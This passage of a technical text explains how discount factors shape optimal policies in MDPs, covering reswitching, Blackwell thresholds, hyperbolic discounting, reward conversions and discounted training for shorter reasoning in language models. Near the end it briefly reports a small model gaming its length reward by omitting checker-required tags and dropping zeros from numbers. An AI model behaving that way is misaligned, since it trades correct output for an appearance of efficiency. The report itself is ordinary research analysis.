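In some MDPs, the optimal policy does not switch as γ changes. In a maze with deterministic moves and a reward in only one state, the agent should take the shortest path to that state at every positive γ, then stay there or return as quickly as possible.

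Suppose a designer can choose the rewards, which may depend on the action, but not the transition probabilities. In any state where two actions, a and b, have different transition probabilities, the designer can make the optimal action switch from a to b as γ rises. The designer sets b's immediate reward slightly below a's, penalises all other actions in that state heavily, and adds a reward of 1 in every state that b makes more likely than a does. At γ = 0, a is optimal. As γ rises from 0, b's advantage on the next step grows in proportion to γ, while effects on later steps grow at most in proportion to γ². If a's advantage in immediate reward is small enough, b therefore becomes better than a. If all actions in a state have the same transition probabilities, the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal at every γ.

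When rewards depend only on the state, the designer has less freedom. With deterministic moves, a switch in state s is possible exactly when the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. More precisely, there must be two states u and w that the agent can reach from s in one step, and a state x that it can reach in one step from w but not from u. In addition, at least one of these must hold:

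- The agent cannot move directly from s to x.
- The agent can neither stay in u nor move from u to w.

If the first condition holds, rewards of 0.1 in u and 1 in x make the optimal policy switch as γ increases. An agent with γ near 0 goes to u, but going through w reaches the larger reward on the second step. u would stop being best by γ ≈ 0.115, where 0.1 + γ²/(1−γ) = γ, even if the agent could go from u to x in two steps and stay there forever, while the route through w allowed only one visit to x. If the second condition holds, rewards of 1 in u, 0.99 in w and 0.9 in x create a similar switch. Going to w gives the agent 0.01 less reward on the first step but 0.9 on the second, when an agent in u can reach no reward.

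If neither condition holds, the agent can go straight from s to x, and from u it can either stay in u or move to w. If reaching x through w were worth a smaller reward now, going straight to x would be better still. So the agent should not give up u for w at any γ.

Random transitions can break this pattern, even when only one state has a reward. Suppose one action has an even chance of reaching that state on the next step and otherwise ends the task, while another is certain to reach it in two steps. The first action is better when γ is below 0.5, and the second is better when γ is above 0.5. Finding a general condition for when random transitions allow such a switch, if rewards depend only on the state, is still an open problem.

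## Surprising effects of a discount-factor mismatch

At the fork, the optimal policy switches only once, at γ ≈ 0.707, so everyone with a discount factor above that agrees with the robot about going far. In other decisions, a listener whose discount factor is close to the agent's may disagree with it while one whose discount factor is further away agrees, and two agents with almost equal discount factors may behave in opposite ways forever. Some people's discounting doesn't fit any value of γ, and their preferences can reverse just because time passes.

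### Closer discount factors, less agreement

Suppose an agent can choose between two payment plans. "Split" pays 4 now and 10 two steps later. "Lump" pays 13 on the next step and nothing else. Split is worth 4 + 10γ² and lump is worth 13γ, so the two are equal when

10γ² − 13γ + 4 = 0.

The solutions are γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. Split is better below 0.5 and above 0.8, and lump is better in between.

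| Discount factor | Value of split | Value of lump | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 | split |
| 0.7 | 8.9 | 9.1 | lump |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 11.7 | split |

An agent with γ = 0.9 chooses split. A listener with γ = 0.4 agrees, but a listener with γ = 0.7 would choose lump, despite having a discount factor much closer to the agent's.

The agent and the listener at 0.4 both choose split, but for different reasons. The listener wants the immediate 4, while the agent cares more about the total, which is 14 for split and 13 for lump. If the later payment fell from 10 to 9, the listener would still choose split but the agent would choose lump.

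The average of 0.4 and 0.9 is 0.65, and at that discount factor lump is better. Averaging the discount factors of two people who agree on the best policy can therefore give a policy that neither would choose, just as averaging their transition probabilities can.

For a choice between two fixed streams of rewards, counting sign changes can quickly rule out a second switch. The differences between the rewards at each step are the coefficients of a polynomial in the discount factor, and by Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes. Subtracting lump from split leaves 4, −13 and 10, which changes sign twice, so the preferred option can switch twice. At the fork, subtracting near from far leaves −4, 0 and 8, which changes sign once, so the preferred option can switch only once. If one option gives lower rewards up to some step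 and higher rewards from then on, two people who agree on which option to choose also agree with everyone whose discount factor lies between theirs.

Financial analysts meet the same problem when they use the internal rate of return, the interest rate at which a project's discounted payments add up to zero. An interest rate r corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1+r), so the decision switches between taking on the project and doing nothing at an internal rate of return. *The Mathematics of Income Property Valuation* (2025) gives the example of a project that costs $1,000, pays $1,450 and $1,500 over the next two periods, and then incurs a closing cost of $2,200, for instance to clean up the site. The project has two internal rates of return, 28.52% and 39.34%, and is profitable only between them, when γ is between about 0.72 and 0.78.

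An investor who discounts at 20% rejects the project because the clean-up cost still weighs heavily. An investor who discounts at 50% gives the clean-up cost much less weight, but also discounts the income so heavily that it no longer covers the outlay and the clean-up. The profit in between is tiny ($1.59 at 30%), and if the $1,500 payment falls to $1,450, the project is not profitable at any rate.

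A deal can also be profitable over two separate ranges of γ. In an example from *NPV, IRR, PI, PP, and DPP* (2023), a lender charges an application fee of 1, lends 100 one period later and gets 120 back the period after that. The deal is profitable for γ above about 0.82, because of the interest, and for γ below about 0.01, because the lender then cares about almost nothing except the fee.

Economists call this pattern reswitching. In a 1966 example by Paul Samuelson, a firm can make a product with 7 units of labour two periods before the sale, or with 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. Using all the labour at once is cheaper at interest rates below 50% and above 100%, while splitting it is cheaper in between.

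Grand-Clément and Petrik use a similar example to show that a Blackwell optimal policy can be optimal at low discount factors, stop being optimal as the discount factor rises, and then become optimal again. The agent can take a reward of 1 immediately, or get nothing now, 6 on the next step and −8 on the step after that. The delayed rewards are worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only for γ between 0.25 and 0.5.

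They also prove that the optimal policy can switch back and forth between two policies any number of times, at any chosen discount factors. For example, their method can produce a choice between a reward of 1 now and the reward stream 0.616, 4, −14, 20, −10, where the better option changes at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. However, the two options' values never differ by more than 0.016 for γ between 0.2 and 0.8, so agents with discount factors in that range lose very little by following each other's policy.

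### Acting at once or never acting

Suppose a machine has a fault. Repairing it costs 10 and ends the problem, while leaving it costs 1 on every step. An agent that repairs it immediately loses 10. An agent that never repairs it loses 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is the agent's effective horizon. Never repairing is therefore optimal for γ below 0.9, and repairing immediately is optimal for γ above 0.9.

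A compromise, such as waiting five steps and then paying, is never better than both paying immediately and not paying at all. Delaying the repair by one step costs 1 but saves 10(1−γ), because the agent discounts the bill by one more step. The agent faces the same trade-off on every step, so if one delay is worthwhile, so is the next. At γ = 0.89 the saving is 1.1, so the agent never pays. At γ = 0.91 the saving is 0.9, so the agent pays immediately. At γ = 0.9 the saving equals the cost, so every length of delay is optimal.

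The agents at 0.89 and 0.91 have effective horizons of about 9 and 11 steps, and neither would lose much by copying the other. Waiting forever costs the agent at 0.91 a total of 11.11 instead of 10. Its action gap, the loss from waiting one step and then paying, is even smaller at 0.1. As in the cake example, the agent that follows the wrong policy makes the same small mistake on every step.

Someone with a longer horizon may care a great deal about the same choice. At γ = 0.99, paying still costs 10 but waiting forever costs 100. An owner with that discount factor should therefore care whether the machine's operator has a γ of 0.89 or 0.91, even though the operator is almost indifferent between paying and waiting at either value.

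The sudden change from never paying to paying at once depends on the cost of waiting being constant. Suppose the fault gets worse, and waiting costs 0.55 on the first step and 0.1 more on each later step. The agent then pays as soon as the cost of waiting exceeds 10(1−γ), which happens after four steps at γ = 0.91 and after six at γ = 0.89. A small difference in γ therefore changes the timing only slightly.

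### Small differences near 1

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the effective horizon by ten, from 100 steps to 1,000. Even rounding matters in this range, because a discount factor rounded to 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which gives a horizon of 67 to 200 steps.

If the repair costs 500 instead of 10, the discount factor above which repairing is optimal rises from 0.9 to 0.998. Agents with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99 then both wait forever, while an agent with 0.999 repairs. Waiting forever would be an expensive mistake at γ = 0.999, because it costs 1,000, twice as much as the repair.

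These disagreements stop above the Blackwell threshold, the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. The threshold is about 0.707 for the robot's fork, 0.789 for the taxi driver, 0.8 for the payment plans and 0.9 for the original repair. Any two agents with discount factors above the threshold have the same set of optimal policies, even if one has a horizon of a thousand steps and the other a million.

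Every optimal policy above the threshold must be Blackwell optimal, so the threshold can be higher than the point from which a particular Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. In the example where taking 1 immediately is optimal again from γ = 0.5, Grand-Clément and Petrik include another option that pays 8/3 on the next step and −16/9 on the step after. This option is worth 1 at γ = 0.75 and less at every other discount factor. An agent at 0.75 may therefore choose it, even though it isn't Blackwell optimal, so the threshold is 0.75. Earlier papers often overlooked the difference between these two points.

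### How close to 1 the threshold can be

A repair that costs C has its threshold at 1 − 1/C, which can be as close to 1 as one likes. A general bound therefore has to depend on the numbers in the MDP. Allamigeon and colleagues assume n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. In terms of the effective horizon, their result is that the threshold satisfies

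1/(1−γ) ≤ 1 + 4W Mⁿ⁻¹ B,

where B is the number of ways to choose (n+1)/2 items, rounded down, from n + 1.

For an MDP with five states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the bound is 800,001 steps. Grand-Clément and Petrik's 2023 bound is about 4 × 10¹⁴¹ steps for the same MDP. Part of the improvement comes from comparing only policies that differ in one state, which also gave the tighter limit on the number of switches.

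Thresholds really can be very close to 1. In a five-state version of an example by Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent can do nothing, or spend 1 on an attempt to win a prize that pays 1 on every step forever. To win, it has to pass four stages in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, and a failure at any stage sends it back to the start. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.0001, and the prize starts four steps after the agent pays. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if

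0.0001 × γ⁴/(1−γ) > 1.

This requires an effective horizon of about 10,004 steps, or γ ≈ 0.9999. An agent with γ = 0.999 never tries, and an agent with γ = 0.99999 tries again after every failure. Each additional stage makes the required horizon about ten times longer.

The example proves that the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ in the bound is unavoidable. No one has yet shown whether the factor B, which roughly doubles with each extra state, is also necessary.

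The threshold can't approach 1 as quickly when transitions are deterministic. For deterministic MDPs with a fixed limit on the size of the rewards, the logarithm of the horizon at the threshold grows at most in proportion to √n log n. Allamigeon and colleagues also construct deterministic MDPs in which this logarithm grows at least in proportion to (n log n)^(1/3).

The construction starts from a polynomial with integer coefficients. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or go around a loop whose rewards are the polynomial's coefficients, in order. The threshold is the polynomial's largest root between 0 and 1. For example, a loop with rewards 4, −13 and 10 has a threshold of 0.8, the same as for the payment plans. A loop with a threshold very close to 1 therefore requires a polynomial with a root very close to 1.

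If the goal is only to maximize average reward per step, a shorter horizon is enough. For a deterministic MDP with 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, every policy that is optimal under discounting also maximizes the average reward once the effective horizon exceeds about 667,000 steps. This bound grows only with the cube of the number of states.

Given an upper bound on the threshold, an ordinary algorithm for discounted MDPs can find a Blackwell optimal policy by using a γ above the bound. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that some algorithms become slow when γ is so close to 1. Interior-point methods for linear programming avoid this problem because their running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ rather than on the horizon.

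*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the threshold to training AI models on reasoning problems. Each problem has its own threshold below 1, so for any finite set of problems, a γ above the largest threshold is high enough for all of them. Adding a problem can raise the required γ, and an infinite set may have no suitable γ below 1. For example, repairs that cost 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have thresholds of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so no γ below 1 is high enough for every repair.

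### Preferences that change with time

So far, every agent has multiplied a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Suppose a person instead multiplies it by 1/(1+t), which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. Offered 5 now or 8 on the next step, this person values the options at 5 and 4 and takes the 5. If both rewards are three steps further away, the values are 5/4 = 1.25 and 8/5 = 1.6, so the person prefers to wait for the 8. Three steps later, when the 5 is available immediately, the person switches to taking it.

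This can't happen with a constant γ. Moving both rewards three steps further away multiplies both values by γ³, so their order stays the same.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites experiments in which many people show such a reversal. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which ways of discounting avoid reversals. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent if it never has a reason to change its plan, whatever environment it is in. This is the case exactly when, for every time k, there is a constant αₖ such that

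d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

The condition is sufficient because multiplying all the remaining weights by the same positive constant doesn't change which plan is best. It is necessary because, if the ratio of the weights on an earlier and a later reward changes as time passes, then for some reward sizes an agent choosing between the two reverses its preference. For the person choosing between 5 and 8, the weight on the 8 is 80% of the weight on the 5 when the 5 is three steps away, but only 50% when the 5 is available immediately.

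If the weights depend only on the delay, the condition requires the same ratio between successive weights at every delay, so the weights must be γᵗ. Robert Strotz had already proved this in 1955. Weights that also depend on the date can be time-consistent without a constant γ. For example, a person may give full weight to every reward before a deadline and none to rewards after it.

A group may also discount inconsistently even if all its members are time-consistent. The average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1+t). If the members' discount factors are spread evenly over that range and the group averages their valuations, its preferences reverse in the same way as those of the person choosing between 5 and 8.

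### Plans that never come true

Suppose the owner of the faulty machine uses the weight 1/(1+t). Repairing it now costs 10, but waiting one step first costs only 1 + 10/2 = 6. Postponing the repair from k to k + 1 steps from now adds 1/(k+1) to the cost of waiting and saves 10/((k+1)(k+2)) on the repair. The saving is larger until k = 8, when the two are equal, so the best plan is to pay in eight or nine steps, at a total cost of 3.83.

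One step later the owner faces the same problem, and the best plan is again to pay in eight or nine steps, so the owner never pays. An agent with γ = 0.89 never pays either, but it doesn't plan to, because waiting forever is the best choice by its own weights. The owner's weights make waiting forever the worst possible choice, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

Lattimore and Hutter describe a similar trap for an agent that counts only rewards on the current step and the next one. It can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 on the next step, 3/4 on the one after and so on. The reward on the next step is always larger, so the agent always waits and never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 would collect 3/4 on the third step.

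Programs that play chess and similar games often use this kind of discounting, because they look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter note that this seems to cause serious problems only rarely, presumably because most strategy games don't reward delay in this way.

An agent that foresees its changes of mind can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game and looking for an equilibrium, a policy from which no later self would gain by deviating alone. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists under mild conditions, but there may be several, with different values. In the example with growing rewards, one equilibrium is to collect on any odd-numbered step and another is to collect on any even-numbered step. From the first step, the agent gets 1/2 under the odd-numbered policy and 2/3 under the even-numbered one.

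Slight inconsistency in discounting, such as that caused by small rounding errors in γᵗ, can't make an agent behave very badly. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, measured with the initial discount weights, by adding up how much the weights change from each step to the next and from the first step to the last. If each of these changes is at most 0.001 and only the first 100 steps matter, the loss is at most 0.1.

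### Listeners whom no single γ describes

A listener who weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t) may approve of the robot's policy in advance and object to it later. Two steps before the fork, the listener values the near delivery at 4/3 ≈ 1.33 and the far delivery at 8/5 = 1.6, so agrees that the robot should go far. At the fork, the values are 4 and 8/3 ≈ 2.67, and the listener would go near. No single γ fits both judgments, because preferring the far delivery requires a γ above 0.707 and preferring the near one requires a γ below it.

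If the robot models this listener with a single γ, it will get at least one of these judgments wrong. To predict them all, it needs to know how the listener's weights depend on delay and when the listener will judge the decision. Predicting what the listener would do in the robot's place is harder, because it also depends on whether the listener foresees changing their own mind.

No single γ describes a listener with a deadline either. With three or more steps left at the fork, this listener values the far delivery at 8 and would go far. With one or two steps left, they value it at nothing and would go near. But this listener is time-consistent. If the robot will reach the fork with only two steps left, the listener would choose near both when planning the trip and at the fork. A single list of weights, with one weight per date, is enough to predict both judgments.

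## How one kind of difference can imitate, cancel or offset another

Suppose three listeners would all take the near delivery at the fork. Each has a model that differs from the robot's in one number.

| What the listener has changed | Far reward | Success rate | Discount factor | Value of going far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far reward | 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.24 |
| Success rate | 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.24 |
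| Discount factor | 10 | 0.8 | 0.636 | 3.24 |

All three value going near at 4 and going far at 3.24, so we can't tell from their choices at this fork which number each has changed. We might be able to tell more from a different task. If a shortcut removed one step of the delay, going far would be worth 3.60 to the first two listeners, who would still go near, and 5.09 to the impatient one, who would switch to going far.

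### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A change in transition probabilities can imitate a lower discount factor, because γ can be read as the chance of surviving each step. Lowering γ from γ₁ to γ₂ has the same effect as keeping γ₁ and adding a chance of 1 − γ₂/γ₁, after every step, that the task ends with no further reward. A reward t steps away then has a weight of γ₁ᵗ × (γ₂/γ₁)ᵗ = γ₂ᵗ. The impatient listener therefore acts like someone who has the robot's γ of 0.9 but expects the robot to have a 29% chance of breaking down after each step.

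An agent that expects only negative rewards benefits from reaching an end state with zero reward. The owner of the faulty machine never pays for the repair at γ = 0.89. An owner with γ = 0.99 also never pays for it if there is a 10% chance after each step that someone will scrap the machine, ending the problem.

The conversion also works without a new end state. Suppose that after every step, whatever its state and action, the agent has a 1 − γ₂/γ₁ chance of being moved to one fixed state. The value of that state has the same weight in every action value, so it shifts them all by the same constant. The action gaps and the optimal policies are therefore the same as with a discount factor of γ₂.

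Transition probabilities can't imitate a higher discount factor as easily as a lower one, because the chance of surviving each step would have to exceed 1. At γ = 0, changing the transition probabilities doesn't affect the agent's choices.

### Rewriting a difference as a change in rewards

Rewards can imitate a change in γ in either direction. Csáji and Monostori prove that an agent with discount factor γ₁ has the same optimal values as one with γ₂ if its rewards are

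r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ₂ − γ₁) Σ P(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′),

where V₂ is the optimal value at γ₂. Their proof works up from tasks with one step to tasks of any length, but the Bellman equation gives the result directly. Adding γ₁ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′) to both sides leaves r(s, a) + γ₂ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′) on the right, which is the action value at γ₂. Every action value therefore stays the same, and so does the set of optimal policies.

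The table shows the rewards that make a robot with γ = 0.9 behave as if its discount factor were 0.5.

| State and action | Original expected reward | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fork, near | 4 | 4 |
| Fork, far | 0 | −1.6 |
| Road, continue | 0 | −3.2 |
| Doorstep, continue | 8 | 8 |

For a robot with γ = 0.9 and the converted rewards, going far is worth −1.6 − 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.81 × 8 = 2, the same as for a robot with γ = 0.5 and the original rewards. The penalties along the way offset the higher discount factor, so both robots make the same choice.

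The same argument covers transition probabilities. A model that uses P₁ can imitate P₂ if γ Σ [P₂(s′ | s, a) − P₁(s′ | s, a)] V₂(s′) is added to its reward. For example, someone who thinks the road is closed half the time, and that a closed road ends the task, acts like someone who thinks the road is always open but that entering it lowers the reward by 3.24.

Changing the transition probabilities can't always reproduce the effect of changing the rewards. Csáji and Monostori give the example of an MDP in which every reward is zero. Its optimal value is zero whatever the transition probabilities are, so changing them can't reproduce the effect of a nonzero reward. The fork has a milder version of this problem. If the near reward is 9, no success rate can make the robot go far, because even a certain delivery is worth only 8.1. Raising the far reward to 15 makes going far worth 9.72, so the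 robot switches.

### Carrying the optimal policies to a new discount factor

Csáji and Monostori's converted reward depends on the action, even when the original reward depends only on the state. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses a conversion that avoids this. Let V be the optimal value at the old discount factor γ, and T the transition matrix of a policy that is optimal there. The reward for the new discount factor γ* is

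R′ = (I − γ*T)V,

or, for a single state, R′(s) = V(s) − γ* maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that this keeps both the optimal values and the set of optimal policies. The formula rearranges the Bellman equation at γ*, so V solves that equation by construction. When rewards depend only on the current state, the best action is the one with the highest expected V at the next state. The ranking of actions is therefore the same at both discount factors, provided that γ* is above zero. At γ* = 0, all actions tie. Each action gap, however, becomes γ*/γ times its old size.

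The conversion doesn't preserve the ranking of the other policies, as a small example shows. An agent moves from the start to A or B, and from A to C or D. The task ends after B, C or D. The old discount factor is 0.5 and the new one is 0.9.

| State | Reward at γ = 0.5 | Optimal value | Reward at γ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| A | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
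| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| Route | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 5 | 5 |
| A, then D | 2.5 | −3.1 |
| B | 1.5 | −1.3 |

The best route and its value are the same in both models, but the other two routes swap ranks. Going to B is a mistake on the first step, while going from A to D is a mistake on the second. The higher discount factor gives the later mistake more weight. Csáji and Monostori's conversion also swaps the ranks of the two routes, for the same reason.

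The two agents therefore behave the same only while the best route is open. If C closes, the agent with γ = 0.5 still goes to A, but the one with γ = 0.9 goes to B.

### What choices reveal about the model

An observer can't tell from optimal behaviour which component of a model is responsible for it, even if the observer also knows the optimal values. Turner proves that these values determine the rewards if the transition probabilities and γ are known, but without the transition probabilities, different rewards can fit the same values. In one of the thesis's examples, three states have optimal values of 1.5, 1 and 1.4, and γ is 0.5. If the agent's best move from the first state leads to the second, the first state's reward must be 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If it leads to the third, the reward must be 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.8.

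Observing the agent under several known reward functions helps separate the effect of the discount factor from that of the transitions. Turner shows that in a deterministic MDP, the optimal values are enough to recover both γ and the possible moves if they are known for every reward function that gives 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. For example, a state one step away from the rewarded state has γ times the rewarded state's value. With random transitions this can fail, because an action that is never strictly best does not affect the optimal values.

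Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s, using people's choices to estimate their preferences. Their models usually add a random taste to each option, so that people in the same situation sometimes choose differently. An observer can then infer the action gaps from how often people choose each option, and so learns much more than from a single optimal policy.

Even knowing how often people choose each option isn't enough to find their discount factor. In 1987 John Rust modelled how the superintendent of a bus depot in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines, but could not estimate the discount factor precisely and fixed it at 0.9999. In 1994 Rust showed that the difficulty is general, because some reward function explains the choices at any discount factor if the rewards are unrestricted. Csáji and Monostori's formula shows why, since it preserves every action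 value and therefore how often people choose each option.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that once an economist assumes the discount factor, the distribution of the random tastes and the reward of one reference option in every state, the choices determine all the other rewards. To estimate the discount factor too, the economist needs a further restriction, such as assuming that two situations differ in their future prospects but not in their immediate rewards.

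An observer can work out the discount factor γ without knowing the far reward by comparing two forks with roads of different lengths. Suppose the observer knows that the near delivery is worth 4 and that the expected far reward is the same at both forks. The observer learns from the choices that going far is better by 2.48 when the reward is two steps away and by 1.83 when it is three steps away. Going far is therefore worth 6.48 at the first fork and 5.83 at the second. The extra step multiplies the value by γ, so dividing 5.83 by 6.48 gives a γ of 0.9.

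Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that a restriction of this kind gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown, but that the equation can have several solutions. For example, someone known to be indifferent between the split and lump payment plans could have a discount factor of either 0.5 or 0.8.

Agreement on an action doesn't show that two models match, because errors can cancel. Suppose a listener has a γ of 0.65 and believes that far deliveries always succeed. Going far is then worth 4.23, so the listener approves of the robot's choice to go far. If someone corrects only the success rate, that value drops to 3.38 and the listener starts to object, so a partial explanation can create a disagreement.

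### Planning with a lower discount factor on purpose

Sometimes a second difference from the true model makes an agent's policy better. Jiang and colleagues found that an agent with little data can do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate its policy.

Suppose the true success rate of far deliveries is 0.4, so the robot should go near, and the robot has seen only one far delivery. If that delivery succeeded, which has probability 0.4, the robot estimates a success rate of 1. Planning with γ = 0.9, it then values going far at 8.1, goes far and loses 0.76. Planning with γ = 0.6, it values going far at 3.6 at most, so it always goes near, which is the right choice. But if the true success rate is 0.8, the robot should go far. Planning with γ = 0.6, it still always goes near and loses 2.48, while with γ = 0.9 it loses that much only if the one delivery it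 saw failed.

Jiang and colleagues prove a bound that contains both effects. Let H be the effective horizon used for planning and H_eval the one used for evaluation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has n samples of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ (H_eval − H) + 2H² √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n) ).

The first term is the value lost by ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as the planning horizon grows. The second is the value lost to errors in the estimated model, which build up over the horizon.

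|Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and the planning γ. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy if no immediate rewards tie. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set, because a chance of moving to a fixed state can imitate the lower discount factor. A planner with a higher γ therefore has more policies to choose from, and more opportunities to pick one that merely fits the noise in its data. In random MDPs, *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the number of these policies seems to grow gradually with γ, so lowering γ a little limits overfitting a little.

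If |Π| is held at its maximum, the planning horizon that minimises the bound grows with the square root of n. For ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, this horizon is about 3 steps with 1,000 samples per action and 30 steps with 100,000. But the bound is too loose to give a good estimate of the loss. With an evaluation γ of 0.99 and 1,000 samples, its lowest value is 98.5, while the largest possible loss is 100.

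The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated random MDPs with ten states and two actions, estimated a model of each from random trajectories, and planned in each model with a range of discount factors. They evaluated the resulting policies in the true MDP at γ = 0.99. Intermediate discount factors produced the best policies, and the best discount factor rose with more trajectories.

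*POMRL* (2022) found the same pattern for agents that learn a series of related tasks. Using more samples, or giving more weight to accurate prior knowledge of the transition probabilities, lowered the loss and raised the best discount factor. Both therefore depend on how accurate the model is, whether that accuracy comes from new data or from earlier tasks.

The first term of the bound can greatly overstate the loss from planning with a short horizon. A robot that knows the true model can plan with γ = 0.75 instead of 0.9 and lose nothing, because both values are above the Blackwell threshold of its task. Lefebvre and Durand build this threshold into a new bound, which also depends on how much the agent's actions affect the transition probabilities. When actions have almost no effect, errors in the model do little harm. The new bound is tighter than the older one when the estimated model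 meets a quality condition. Computing it requires the true model, so Lefebvre and Durand offer it as a guide for designing rules of thumb.

A designer can also shorten the horizon and change the rewards to make up for it. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) in effect uses Csáji and Monostori's formula with a guess in place of the optimal value. For a robot that plans with γ = 0.5 but should act as if γ were 0.9, the formula adds 0.4 times the guessed value of the next state to each reward. Guesses of 5 for the road and 6 for the doorstep are well below the true values of 7.2 and 8, but they make going far worth 5.2, which is enough for the robot to choose correctly.

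*Reward Tweaking* (2020) has the agent learn the substitute rewards instead, so that planning over a short horizon maximises the original total reward. It also bounds the effect of errors in the transition probabilities. The bounds are tighter if the errors are concentrated near the end of the task. This is common because agents often start in the same few states and collect most of their data there.

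### Shorter reasoning in language models

Reasoning language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, and training for accuracy alone can make it longer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2025, discounts the reward for a correct answer during training, although the goal is still to maximise undiscounted accuracy.

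Each step in this MDP is a token, a word or part of a word. The model receives

γᴷ × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. A wrong answer earns no correctness reward however short it is. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. The researchers added a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can forget how to reason.

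If a policy answers correctly with probability p, and its correct solutions take L steps on average, its discounted value for γ close to 1 is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L − 1)].

The paper proves that a Blackwell optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, has the highest accuracy in the class of policies considered and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct solutions on average.

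In this setting, discounting acts much like a small penalty per token, and the paper suggests that several methods using such penalties should also put accuracy first and length second. But discounting ignores the length of failed attempts, while a flat per-token penalty also rewards a model for giving up early on problems it can't solve.

The guarantee holds only if γ is above the threshold for the problem. Suppose one policy is 91% accurate with 200 tokens and another is 90% accurate with 100. The shorter one has the higher discounted value unless γ is above about 0.99989. The paper also proves a general bound on the threshold, but the bound gets extremely close to 1 as the number of states grows, and in a language model every sequence of tokens is a state. In practice, the researchers searched for the lowest γ that kept training accuracy at the level of the undiscounted model. The theory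 explains why such a γ can exist, but only the experiments support the claim that they found one.

The table compares training with and without discounting on sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
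| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave responses 14% to 22% shorter on the last four tests, and its accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +9.5 points. The results on GSM8K and MATH are the most reliable, because they average over three training runs. The large gains on AMC and AIME are weaker evidence, since these competitions have only a few dozen problems.

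The comparison also depends on how the researchers trained the models. Shorter answers provide less text to learn from, so where this mattered, the researchers adjusted the number of attempts per problem to give both methods a similar number of tokens.

On a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors consistently shortened responses but could reduce accuracy. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the automatic checker needed, or saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers.

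## What an observer with a wrong model infers from a policy

Someone who watches the robot pass up the near delivery may want to know what it is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. The observer usually has to assume the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and either assumption may be wrong.

How much this matters depends on what the rewards are for. Skalse and Abate point out that an engineer who wants a machine to copy an expert needs only rewards that reproduce the expert's behaviour. Someone who wants to know the agent's goals needs the true rewards, or something close to them.

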